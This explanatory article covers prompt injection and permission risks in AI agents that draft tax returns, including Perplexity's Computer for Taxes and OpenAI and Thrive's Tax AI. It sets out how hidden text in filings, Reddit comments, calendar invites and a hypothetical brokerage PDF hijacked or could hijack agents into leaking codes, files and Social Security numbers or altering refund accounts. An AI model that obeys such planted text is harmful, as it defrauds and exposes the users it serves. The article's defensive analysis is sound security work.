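# Prompt injection and permission risks in AI agents that fill in forms and prepare tax returns

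## How an AI agent fills in forms, and how text it reads can redirect it

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or calling a software tool, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text it has received so far. Chatbots use the same kind of model to answer questions, but agents also open a person's documents, log in to websites, and fill in and sometimes send official forms. Companies have begun to build agents that prepare United States tax returns.

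An agent can make a mistake and act on it. It can also follow an instruction that neither its user nor its developer gave, because somebody planted it in an email, a PDF or a web page that the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In either case, the damage depends on the agent's permissions, meaning what the surrounding system lets it read, change or send, regardless of what the model decides.

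Tax returns are a useful running example because the documents behind them come from many senders, the finished form carries a Social Security number and often a bank account number, and a taxpayer cannot easily withdraw a return after filing it. About 26% of people were using AI to file in the 2026 season, up from 11% a year earlier, according to an Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* This is weak evidence of how many people use agents to prepare returns, because the figure also includes people who asked a chatbot a question, and CBS News does not separate the two groups.

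### From a request to a filled-in field

Suppose a woman asks an agent to complete the wages page of her return on a tax website. She gives it a folder that holds her W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a year's pay and the tax withheld from it. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the material the model will work from. The prompt usually starts with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the actions the model may request, followed by the woman's request and then her documents. The software can extract text directly from most PDFs. It adds a photograph of a paper form either as an image or as the text that a character-recognition program finds in it.

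The web page comes next, and developers choose which version the model receives. They can send the page's HTML code, which contains every field and label along with comments, metadata and elements that a browser never displays. They can send the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers build for screen readers, in which each field is one line giving its type, label and current value. Or they can send a screenshot, which shows roughly what a person would see and requires the model to work out where to click. Some agents use a combination of these.

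From all this the model produces its next piece of text, which is a request in a fixed format to take an action, such as typing 61200 into the field for wages. The model only writes the request. The surrounding software interprets it, checks that the agent has permission for it, carries it out in the browser and adds the result, either the updated page or an error message, to the prompt. The model then predicts again from the longer prompt. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or the software stops it, for example to ask the woman for approval before filing the return. A sentence from a PDF that entered the prompt at the start may still be there forty steps later, when the agent reaches the field for the refund account.

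The format in which an agent receives a page affects security as well as cost. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 planted instructions from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. The researchers suggest that plain text fares worst because it lacks the markup that would reveal a sentence as hidden. Part of the apparent safety of the longer formats comes from failed runs, because some pages exceeded what some models could take in. Runs failed outright 20.3% of the time with HTML and 25.8% with the raw response. Summarising a page is also easier to study than filling in a form, so these percentages should not be applied to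 form-filling agents. The study did not test screenshots, which should remove pure white-on-white text but would still show visible instructions.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore instructions in a document

By the time the model predicts an action, the developer's rules, the woman's request, the W-2 and the web page have become one sequence of tokens, the small units a language model processes. Developers label the parts and train models to prioritize their own and the user's instructions over anything in a document. But the labels are in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, since there is only ever the "next token" inside the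 model.

The comparison in his title is with an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into the username box. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the username early, and then a command of their own, which the database runs. That command could delete a whole table. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and supplies the username separately. The database then handles whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

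In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison hoped for the same remedy, an interface with one input for instructions and another for data. He was discussing examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before, in which a sentence submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and print something else. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and popularised it, although a Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI in the same month as "command injection". A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate inputs for instructions and data, and that attacks through the data input still worked. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had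 no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added to the first post that separating the two with a parameterised prompt looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He recommends techniques such as marking off external text and training models to treat it as untrusted, which lower the odds of a successful attack. However, they do not guarantee protection for every possible input, as a parameterised query does against SQL injection. He therefore places more emphasis on ordinary software that limits what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

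### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the AI tool, as happened in many early cases. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. The attackers were the bot's own users, and they embarrassed the company.

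In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and demonstrated working attacks on systems that included GPT-4. The victim is the user, who typed nothing unusual and may never see the text. For the woman with the W-2, the instruction could be in an invoice from a contractor, a PDF from a landlord or a web page that the agent consults about a deduction. The law and technology site LLRX points out that the attacker doesn't need to hide the instruction, since it works on the model in the same way in visible prose or a quoted email. An agent that copies a false figure from an invoice has carried out its task faithfully on bad data, so this is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection and can be handled with the usual checks.

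Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for planted text and confirmed 12,075 instances, on 9,676 pages at 285 sites. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387, about 70% of which were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or system instructions, while 2,499 were traps that site owners set to expose bots by asking any AI to include a given word in its answer. Such traps appear in form submissions and on account sign-up pages. This suggests that a form-filling agent is more likely to encounter a site owner's test than an attempt at theft. However, the crawl may under-represent pages behind a login, where most tax forms are, and it would have missed sites that show planted text only to agents.

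Even defences that rarely fail are likely to let an attack through if there are enough attempts. LLRX gives the example of 10,000 attempts against defences that stop 9,999 out of 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. One household's paperwork will never contain that many attacks, but a service that prepares returns for thousands of clients might receive them. The attempts are probably not independent, though, because attackers reuse wording that works. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of what they collected.

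### A court filing with hidden text

In the summer of 2026, Matthew Elliott tried indirect injection in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, in which he was representing himself. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes how he put text in 3-point white type into his filings. He directed any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error that needed correcting. No software flagged the text, but someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say that it was the judge, Walter Spader Jr., reading on paper.

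Elliott told the court that he was auditing the court's AI systems. He hid text again after the court warned him, and on the morning of his hearing he filed a concealed greeting and a link to a video, which he called a joke. On 6 August, Spader rejected the explanation and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, but let the lawsuit continue on paper (quoted at length in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish an injection aimed at a court.

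The attempt did not affect the case, because the court does not use AI to review filings. It is also unclear whether it would have worked on a current model. When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a decision, its decision went against Elliott, contrary to the planted text, but this was only one trial of one product. Asked afterwards about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them, though a model's account of why it produced an answer is poor evidence about the cause.

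Spader cited a Brazilian precedent of 12 May. Lawyers in a labour case in Parauapebas had used white text on a white background in their statement of claim to ask any AI tool to draft a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The penalty was 10% of the value of the claim. The labour courts' own AI tool, Galileu, detected the text, if the report in the AI Incident Database's *Brazilian labor courts* is right.

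Spader warned lawyers that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output." The warning applies to anyone who gives documents to an AI, and a tax agent reads mostly incoming documents. In both court cases, the worst likely outcome was a slanted summary or a weak draft, which a lawyer or judge would still have had to adopt. But an agent with permission to file or to send email could carry out the planted instruction itself.

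### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, so that it could record how much computing time each job had used, but ordinary users did not. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

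Every access check in that story worked as designed, but the compiler held one authority from the system and another from the user, and nothing tied each write to the authority that justified it. An agent preparing a tax return is in much the same position. The author of a contractor's invoice cannot open the woman's email or change her refund account, but her agent may be able to do both, and a website would process the agent's request as one from a properly logged-in customer.

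David C thinks the confused deputy is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection. But engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the remedy has to be limiting what the model can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but awkward to apply to tax returns. An employer has no right to fill in an employee's return, so on a strict reading, an agent that had just read the employer's W-2 could not enter the wages. A developer who wanted to follow the rule would have to separate the component that reads documents from the one that acts on the return, and let only checked values pass between them.

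### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the woman's refund never arrives because her return has the wrong bank account number. The cause may be a hijacked action, which is an action the agent takes because of an attacker's text. For example, a line in a PDF might have given a different number, which the agent typed in. The cause may also be an erroneous action, which is a wrong action with no attacker involved. The agent may have misread a digit or copied the number from a statement for an account she has since closed. She sees the same wrong number in the same field whether or not an attacker was involved.

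Text written in good faith can also lead an agent to make a mistake. Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the Treasury, gave CBS News the example of a tax authority form headed "No tax on overtime". A model might conclude from the heading that overtime pay is entirely tax-free, but it is not. Siegel was warning of a possible error and did not report an actual case. Her example shows why misleading words in a document do not prove an attack.

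Telling the two apart requires a record of what the agent read before it acted. David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its use of tools. The difference also matters for prevention. Better models should make fewer slips, and comparing each figure with its source document will catch many of the rest. But an attacker chooses the field where a change pays best and can keep rewording the text until it works.

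The third failure is disclosure of more data than the task needed. For example, the agent might paste the woman's entire W-2, including her Social Security number, into a website's help chat that needed only her employer's name. She would still get a correct return and her refund, so checking the figures would not reveal the disclosure. Planted text can cause this kind of failure, which is then also a hijacked action, but an over-helpful agent can disclose too much without any planted text.

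Danny Werfel, who headed the U.S. Internal Revenue Service from 2023 to 2025, told CBS News that people should never give sensitive personal information to general-purpose chatbots. Someone who wants an agent to complete a tax return cannot follow that advice, because the form requires such information. The user or developer can still limit the data available to the agent at each step. For example, the agent can fill in the wages page using the figures on the W-2, without access to the user's email or last year's return.

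## What Perplexity's Computer for Taxes can read and do

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Computer for Taxes on 2 April 2026, about two weeks before the filing deadline. It is a feature of Computer, a general-purpose agent released in February. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (2026), a subscriber to the $17-a-month Pro plan selects "Navigate my taxes" and uploads her financial documents. The agent reads them, asks follow-up questions about her situation, matches the figures to official Internal Revenue Service (IRS) forms, and drafts a federal return.

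The agent gets its tax law from modules, packages of guidance that it loads as needed. Perplexity bases the modules on IRS materials and can update one when the law changes, without retraining a model. This should help with recent provisions that a model may have missed in training, such as the new deduction for overtime pay. It should also reduce the agent's exposure to planted text, because Perplexity chooses what goes into a module, whereas anyone can write a web page that turns up in a search. But Computer can also search the web, and PYMNTS does not report whether it does so during tax work.

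Computer divides its work among models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Fortune (2026), "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." Using several models makes Computer harder to assess for prompt injection, because two documents for the same return might go to different models, one of which resists planted text better than the other. A good test result for a single model is therefore only partial evidence about Computer.

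The feature can also review a return that a professional has prepared. Perplexity claims that in its own testing, Computer found an attorney-prepared return that understated the overtime deduction by 67%, leaving thousands of dollars unclaimed. Neowin's *Perplexity Computer can now draft IRS returns and audit tax professionals* repeats the claim, but neither Perplexity nor Neowin reports an independent check. Perplexity chose the example, and a single return doesn't show how often Computer misses errors or objects to correct entries. The tax savings may also be smaller than the claim suggests, because a deduction reduces taxable income and not the tax itself. For example, if a return claimed $3,000 instead of about $9,100, the deduction would be 67% too low, but claiming the missing $6,100 would save someone in the 22% tax bracket about $1,340.

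### A test with one W-2

For PYMNTS's *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, a team tried Computer on a real return. They uploaded a W-2, entered the types of income and identified the tax breaks that applied. Computer took about 20 steps, showed each one as it worked, and produced a completed federal form. The final tax balance was $66 lower than on the human-prepared version. PYMNTS does not report which version was right, so the difference could be a saving or a mistake.

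Midway through, Computer asked for a Social Security number. The PYMNTS team declined to give one, and Computer finished the return anyway. This suggests that a taxpayer could withhold the number from the agent and write it on the finished form herself, though she would also have to mask it on any uploaded documents that show it. Some employers shorten the number on an employee's copy of the W-2, but others print it in full, and PYMNTS does not mention which kind its team used.

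PYMNTS also reports complaints from early users. Some said that Computer missed state deductions with recently changed thresholds. Others hit the limit on how much text it can hold at once, which forced it to reload their documents partway through and increased the cost. Several gave up and filed with ordinary tax software. Reloading also adds a security risk, because any instruction planted in a document enters the prompt again each time.

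### Drafting, filing and the rest of Computer

Computer for Taxes most likely drafts returns but does not file them, though the evidence for this comes from journalists and not from a statement by the company. The newsletter Superhuman AI's *Perplexity Computer does your taxes* tells readers how to have Computer "file your taxes", but the steps it lists end with the agent filling in forms. PYMNTS writes that its team "submitted all required forms", which may only mean that they gave Computer the documents, because the same article states twice that the product does not file. ChatAI's *Perplexity Computer Now Helps Users Prepare and Check Tax Returns* (2026) describes the result as a draft for review. Perplexity's help page for the agent, *What is Computer?*, does not mention tax returns or filing.

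Even if the tax feature only drafts returns, Computer itself can do much more. Perplexity says it can browse the web, write and run code, send email, and work in other accounts through hundreds of connectors, which are standing links to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Slack. It can also monitor a user's email and calendar in the background and remember information between sessions. In one of Perplexity's examples, the agent responds to a single request by researching competitors, making a slide deck and emailing it to a team. If a user asked Computer to submit her draft through a filing website, it might refuse, but Perplexity's help page does not describe any block in the surrounding software that would stop it.

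Drafting a simple return requires very few of these abilities, and users can turn each connector on or off.

In July 2026, Perplexity introduced SPACE, which runs each of Computer's tasks in a sandbox that isolates the task's data from other tasks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside it. This should prevent a hijacked agent from reading a password or reaching another customer's files. It would not prevent the agent from misusing access it already has, since an agent with a Gmail connector can send a message without seeing the Gmail password. SPACE can also save a session for up to a week so that the user can finish a return later, but this may keep her documents on Perplexity's systems for longer.

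According to *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, Computer asks for confirmation before it sends an email, posts a message, makes a purchase or deletes something. Adversa AI found no documented check for private data in what the agent sends out. The profile calls for some caution because it gives Computer's overall risk score as 6.2 in one place and 4.00 in another. It also says outgoing traffic is restricted to certain domains, but lists visits to arbitrary web addresses as a way for data to leave. Both statements about traffic could be true if the restriction covers the sandbox but not the agent's separate browser.

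### Permissions at each stage

Each stage of preparing and filing a return requires different access. The last column of the table shows what could go wrong at each stage if the agent had broader permissions than that stage needs, such as access to a whole inbox or a full banking login.

| Stage | What the agent needs | Least permission that suffices | Worst result of a hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
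| Collect documents | This year's income forms and receipts, and sometimes last year's return | Read access to one folder that the taxpayer has filled | The agent sends an attacker every file and email it can reach |
| Look up rules | Current IRS forms and instructions | Read access to a fixed set of IRS material, with no personal data in the queries | A planted web page redirects the agent, which discloses private data or falsifies the return |
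| Log in to a bank or employer | Interest statements or a W-2 | None if the taxpayer downloads the forms; otherwise a read-only link | The agent moves money or changes the account that receives her wages |
| Enter figures | The documents and a blank return | Write access to the income and deduction fields of one draft, with no internet access | The taxpayer signs a return with false figures |
| Enter refund account details | A routing number and an account number | None, because the taxpayer can type them herself | An attacker receives the whole refund |
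| Sign | The taxpayer's approval and proof of her identity | None | The taxpayer appears to have approved a false return |
| Send | The finished return and access to a filing service | None if she files it herself; otherwise permission to send only the version she approved, once, to the IRS | The IRS receives a false return, or an attacker receives a copy |

Computer for Taxes collects documents, looks up rules and enters figures. Its access to bank records is close to the read-only link in the table. McGuirk (2026), in *Plaid and Perplexity expand integration to power personalized financial insights*, announced a week after the tax launch that Perplexity's users could connect more kinds of financial account through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights* describes the access as read-only and covering bank accounts,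 credit cards and loans. A hijacked agent could not use such a link to transfer money, but it could still read far more about a person's spending than a tax return requires. A taxpayer who only needs to report her bank interest could upload the annual interest statement instead.

Signing and sending a return deserve particular care because an agent may already have access to most of what they require. According to the IRS's *Free File Fillable Forms User's Guide*, a person using this free online service needs a Social Security number, a birth date, the adjusted gross income (total income after certain deductions) from last year's return, an email address and a phone that can receive text messages. An agent with access to last year's return and the person's inbox would have nearly everything on this list except the phone.

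Dividing the work into stages helps only if the surrounding software changes the agent's permissions between stages. If the agent can write to the refund account fields from the start, text planted in a document it reads in the first stage can lead it to change those fields later.

### A brokerage statement with hidden text

Suppose the woman with $61,200 in wages is due a $3,000 refund. She also has a small investment account, and in March she receives an email with a PDF labeled as a corrected tax statement from her broker. Brokers do send corrections, so she uploads it with her other documents. The PDF has the right logo and believable dividend figures, but it also has white text on a white background, addressed to any AI that reads the page. This document could do three kinds of damage, each of which depends on a different permission.

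**The refund account number changes.** The hidden text is an instruction to use a different bank account for the refund. The agent needs only permission to write in the draft's account fields to make this change, so cutting off its access to the internet, her email and her bank would not prevent it. The confirmation requests that Adversa AI lists would not catch it either, because they cover sending, posting, buying and deleting, not typing a number into a draft.

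Her income, tax and $3,000 refund are all correct on the finished form. Only the bank details are wrong, and nothing about them looks unusual. She would notice if she compared every digit with her bank's records, but probably not if she only checked that the boxes were filled in. If she files the return, she could lose the $3,000. The simplest protection is for the agent to leave the bank details blank.

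**Her Social Security number goes to the attacker.** For this to happen, the agent must be able to read the number and send it out. It could send it through an email connector, a form on a website, or a web address containing the number, which reaches the attacker's server when the agent opens the page. Removing either ability would prevent the theft.

She would notice nothing unusual on the finished form. The harm may come months later, when someone uses the number to open a credit account or file a return in her name. The evidence would be in the record of the agent's steps, or perhaps in her sent mail. According to Adversa AI, only Enterprise customers get Computer's detailed audit logs, while other subscribers get a basic activity history. She might therefore struggle to work out what had happened.

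The hidden text contains an instruction to claim a $5,000 deduction for overtime that the taxpayer never worked. In the 12% tax bracket, this lowers her tax by $600 and raises her refund from $3,000 to $3,600. The agent needs only permission to enter figures, which it must have to draft any return. An attacker would gain nothing from the false deduction alone, but if the account number were also changed, the attacker could steal $3,600 instead of $3,000.

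This change is the most visible of the three, since the form shows both the deduction and a larger refund. But she might welcome it if she uses an agent because she finds tax forms confusing. She may assume that it has found money she would have missed, which is one of the benefits Perplexity advertises. A provenance record, which shows the source document for each value on the form, would make the problem easier to see. The overtime entry would either have no source or point to a brokerage statement, which would not normally report overtime pay.

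### Attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser

Researchers have carried out thefts of private data like the one in the example on Comet, another Perplexity product, but none of the demonstrations described here was an attack on Computer for Taxes. Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. It runs on the user's own computer and can use the websites where she is already logged in. Perplexity hosts Computer on its own infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Challenges OpenClaw With Managed AI Agent*.

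The first came in August 2025 from Brave, which makes a competing browser. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib planted instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until a reader clicks it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant followed the instructions. It opened her Perplexity account page, copied her email address and began a new login, which made Perplexity email her a one-time code. The assistant read the code in her Gmail, where she was already logged in, and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use them to take over her Perplexity account.

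The assistant obtained the code just by reading the email, so read-only access to an inbox can be dangerous when an agent can also post or send text elsewhere. The user had asked only for a summary of a web page, which did not require access to her email. Chaikin and Sahib therefore recommended that browsers give agents as few permissions as possible and require the user's approval for sensitive actions.

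Brave reported the weakness on 25 July, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The attack appeared to be blocked on 13 August. Brave published its account a week later, then found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed that Comet could also be attacked through text in a screenshot that is invisible to people. Converting a document to an image therefore does not reliably remove hidden instructions.

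On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents, disclosed a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix. Its two original attacks on Comet began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked the assistant to accept the meeting, hidden text sent it to the attacker's website, which supplied further instructions. In one attack, the assistant then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while the user saw only the expected response about the meeting. The whole process took less than a minute, and Comet displayed internal safety warnings only after the data had left the computer. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* lists tax records among the personal files that such an attack could expose.

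The other attack used the password manager 1Password. If the 1Password browser extension was unlocked, the assistant could take stored passwords or give the attacker control of the entire account. 1Password attributed the weakness to the way Comet let its assistant act, not to a flaw in the password manager.

Zenity reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued its first fix on 23 January 2026, according to a timeline that Khushal reposted on a security forum in *PerplexedBrowser*. The fix was a hard rule in the browser that stopped the assistant from opening local files, whatever the model decided. Such a rule has to cover every route to the files, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes two that it missed, both of which used a form of the file's address that the filter did not recognise. Zenity reported both to Perplexity, but its account does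 not mention a fix for the second.

Perplexity has also made Comet ask permission before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). Those requests should make some attacks harder, but they would not necessarily have stopped the file theft, because opening a local file is neither a login nor a purchase. Zenity now also reports successful PleaseFix attacks on the AI assistants in four other browser products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge.

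Adversa AI is only partly right to count PleaseFix as evidence against Computer. The file theft worked because Comet runs on the user's machine and could open her files there. Computer normally runs in Perplexity's cloud, where it can reach the documents she uploads and the accounts she connects but not the rest of her hard drive. However, according to Adversa AI, an extension called Personal Computer gives the agent access to a Mac desktop.

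An attacker could get in a similar way, however, because anyone can send a calendar invitation or an email, and Computer can read both if the user has connected those accounts. Its prompt might then contain both a stranger's instructions and a year of financial documents, and it might also have permission to send email. A taxpayer can reduce this risk by disconnecting her email and calendar before uploading anything.

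## How often OpenAI and Thrive's Tax AI drafts a wrong return

The published tests of Computer for Taxes cover only a few returns. OpenAI has tried a similar system on thousands, together with Thrive Holdings, a company that owns and operates businesses in fields such as accounting. Their system, Tax AI, drafts returns for accountants at Crete, a network of more than 30 firms. It processed 7,000 returns during the 2026 filing season at the firms that joined a pilot, as Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026), in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*, reported on 27 May. Two of the authors work at Thrive and two at OpenAI, so all the figures are the companies' own. (Aravind Srinivasan of Thrive is not Aravind Srinivas, who runs Perplexity.)

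The text of the post does not give the share of drafts that contained an error, but its other figures put some limits on that share. Tests of general-purpose models help interpret them.

### From a client's files to a filed return

Tax AI handles Form 1040, the individual return, and Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts. Data entry alone can take an accountant eight hours for a moderately or highly complex return, partly because clients send handwritten notes, emails and spreadsheets along with their official forms. The accountant uploads these files, adds any notes about the client, and Tax AI prepares a draft.

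Tax AI first organises the files, splits any that contain several documents, and classifies each document. It then extracts values and cites where in the client's files each one came from. For a rented house, the values might include the rent received, repair costs and the number of days the owner rented the house out at a fair price.

Tax AI next matches each value to a field in a tax engine, conventional software that calculates a return by fixed rules. If Tax AI finds a $1,900 repair bill, it has to put $1,900 in the repairs field for the right house. The accountant then reviews the draft, corrects it and approves the filing. Tax AI records what it proposed, what the accountant changed and what the filed return contained.

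This record matters because a changed value is not always Tax AI's mistake. The accountant may prefer a different treatment, or the tax engine may have carried a figure forward from last year's return. In the early version, engineers had to ask the accountants which of these had happened.

### What the companies measured

At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and six weeks later 86% did. Srinivasan and colleagues write that the shares of returns reaching 90% and 100% grew even faster, but they give no figures for either in the text. The improvement is unlikely to come from easier returns, because Tax AI took on harder work over the season. It began with W-2s and the 1099 forms that report other income, then moved on to rental schedules and K-1s, which report a person's share of a partnership's income.

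Getting 75% of fields right is a low threshold for a tax return, because 15 fields on a 60-field return could be wrong. After six weeks, 14% of returns still fell short of that threshold. Tax AI needed about six weeks of work, with substantial oversight by engineers, to reach 90% precision and recall on rental properties. At that level, one in ten of the rental values it extracts is wrong, and it misses one in ten of the values it should find.

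The companies also report that Tax AI drafts returns with "up to 97% accuracy", saves about a third of preparation time and raises throughput by about 50%. The last two figures may be the same finding, since someone who spends a third less time on each return can prepare 50% more of them. One senior accountant cut her tax preparation from 180 hours to 15, but that 92% saving is far above the average, so it's a poor guide to what other accountants can expect.

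The 97% is harder to interpret because the post does not define it. It must describe a later date, an easier group of returns or a different measure, because the average across returns at the six-week mark must have been below 96.5%. It would have been slightly under that even if 86% of the returns had been perfect and the other 14% had fallen just below 75%.

Tax AI's developers judge a draft by comparing it with the return that the accountant filed, so the scores measure agreement with Crete's accountants. If the accountant overlooks a wrong figure in the draft, that figure counts as correct. And a change that reflects only the accountant's preference can count as an error unless someone filters it out. The post mentions no outside check on whether the filed returns were right.

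### From field accuracy to return accuracy

If a return has 60 fields, each with a 97% chance of being right, and errors in different fields are independent, the whole return has about a 16% chance of being right (0.97^60). The average draft would have 1.8 wrong fields. For 90% of such returns to be error-free, each field would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of Tax AI's error rate, because neither the meaning of the 97% nor the number of fields is public. Real errors also cluster. One bad scan can spoil ten values on the same return without affecting any others. A field accuracy of 97% could mean that 97% of returns are perfect and the other 3% are wrong in every field, or that every return has one or two errors and none is perfect.

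Field accuracy can be much higher than the share of fully correct returns. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, tested nine models on 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest field accuracy, at 91.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every checked field right, at only 64.0%. If errors were independent, a model with 91.9% field accuracy would get about 18% of returns entirely right even if each return had just 20 fields, so these models' errors are probably heavily concentrated in certain returns.

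Fable 5.1 also reached the right final outcome on Form 1040 in 81.8% of cases, well above any model's share of perfect returns. A return can evidently show the right refund and still contain a wrong field. An accountant who checks only whether the refund looks reasonable would miss such errors, as well as wrong refunds that look reasonable.

The same gap appears in tax research. On the corporate tax questions in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, Fable 5.1 earned 77.64% with partial credit, but only 49.22% of its answers met every requirement.

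Counting fields also treats all errors as equal. A $3 mistake in the tax and a wrong digit in the refund account number each count as one error, though the second could cost the taxpayer her whole refund.

### Tests of general-purpose models

The New York Times gave four chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, eight invented tax situations from training material written by the filing company TaxSlayer. The chatbots miscalculated the refund or the tax owed by more than $2,000 on average, according to The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), which reprinted the Times article in March. With only eight cases, a few very large errors could account for much of that average.

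The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted each piece of information by IRS form and uploaded the forms. Tax AI does some of this sorting before it extracts anything. In one case, Claude downloaded a missing form from the internet and got the refund right. But an agent that fetches its own documents has more chances to read planted text.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) tested models more systematically, using 51 invented returns from Column Tax, a company that builds a tax engine. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 81% of the checked lines right but only 32.35% of whole returns. Many failures came from tiny errors. For example, Claude Opus 4 used the bracket percentages to calculate the tax on $26,000 and got $2,789, but the IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for anything from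 $26,000 up to $26,050. When each line was allowed to be off by up to $5, Gemini's share of correct returns rose to 51.96%.

These models are now old. The newest results come from *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint that used TaxCalcBench cases for the 2025 tax year. The table shows the percentage of returns with every checked value exactly right.

| Model | Calculates the return directly | Calculates it with web search | Writes a tax program in one attempt | Writes a program and debugs it |
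|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Without web search, the new models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had on the previous year's returns. One likely reason is that Congress changed several rules for 2025, and the models may not have learned the changes in training. Bock's team had avoided this problem by testing 2024 returns only on models whose training data ran into 2025. Search helped in every case, but the best score with search was 66%, so about a third of returns were still wrong.

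In the last two columns, the model instead writes a program from the IRS forms and instructions, and ordinary software runs that program on each return. In the last column, the model also revises the program based on where its results differ from a separate set of worked returns. The gain is large because the model no longer has to carry numbers through dozens of dependent steps.

The perfect score does not rule out errors. Han and colleagues report 51 test returns, but their percentages fit 50 returns for the direct calculations and 40 for the programs. With 40 correct out of 40, the true error rate could be as high as 7%. The test returns also covered only about 73% of the branches in the tax rules, so an error in a rarer situation could go unnoticed.

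The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with reference code on 50 individual calculations, and the results support that caution. Of the seven differences they found, six were mistakes by Opus. In one, its code looked for the label on a spouse's date of birth without the colon at the end, so it never counted the spouse as 65 or older. The seventh was a mistake in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 limit where the instructions specify $200,000.

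These percentages don't apply directly to Tax AI. TaxCalcBench tests only the calculation, with all documents already collected and all values entered correctly. Tax AI collects the documents and enters the values, then leaves the calculation to a tax engine.

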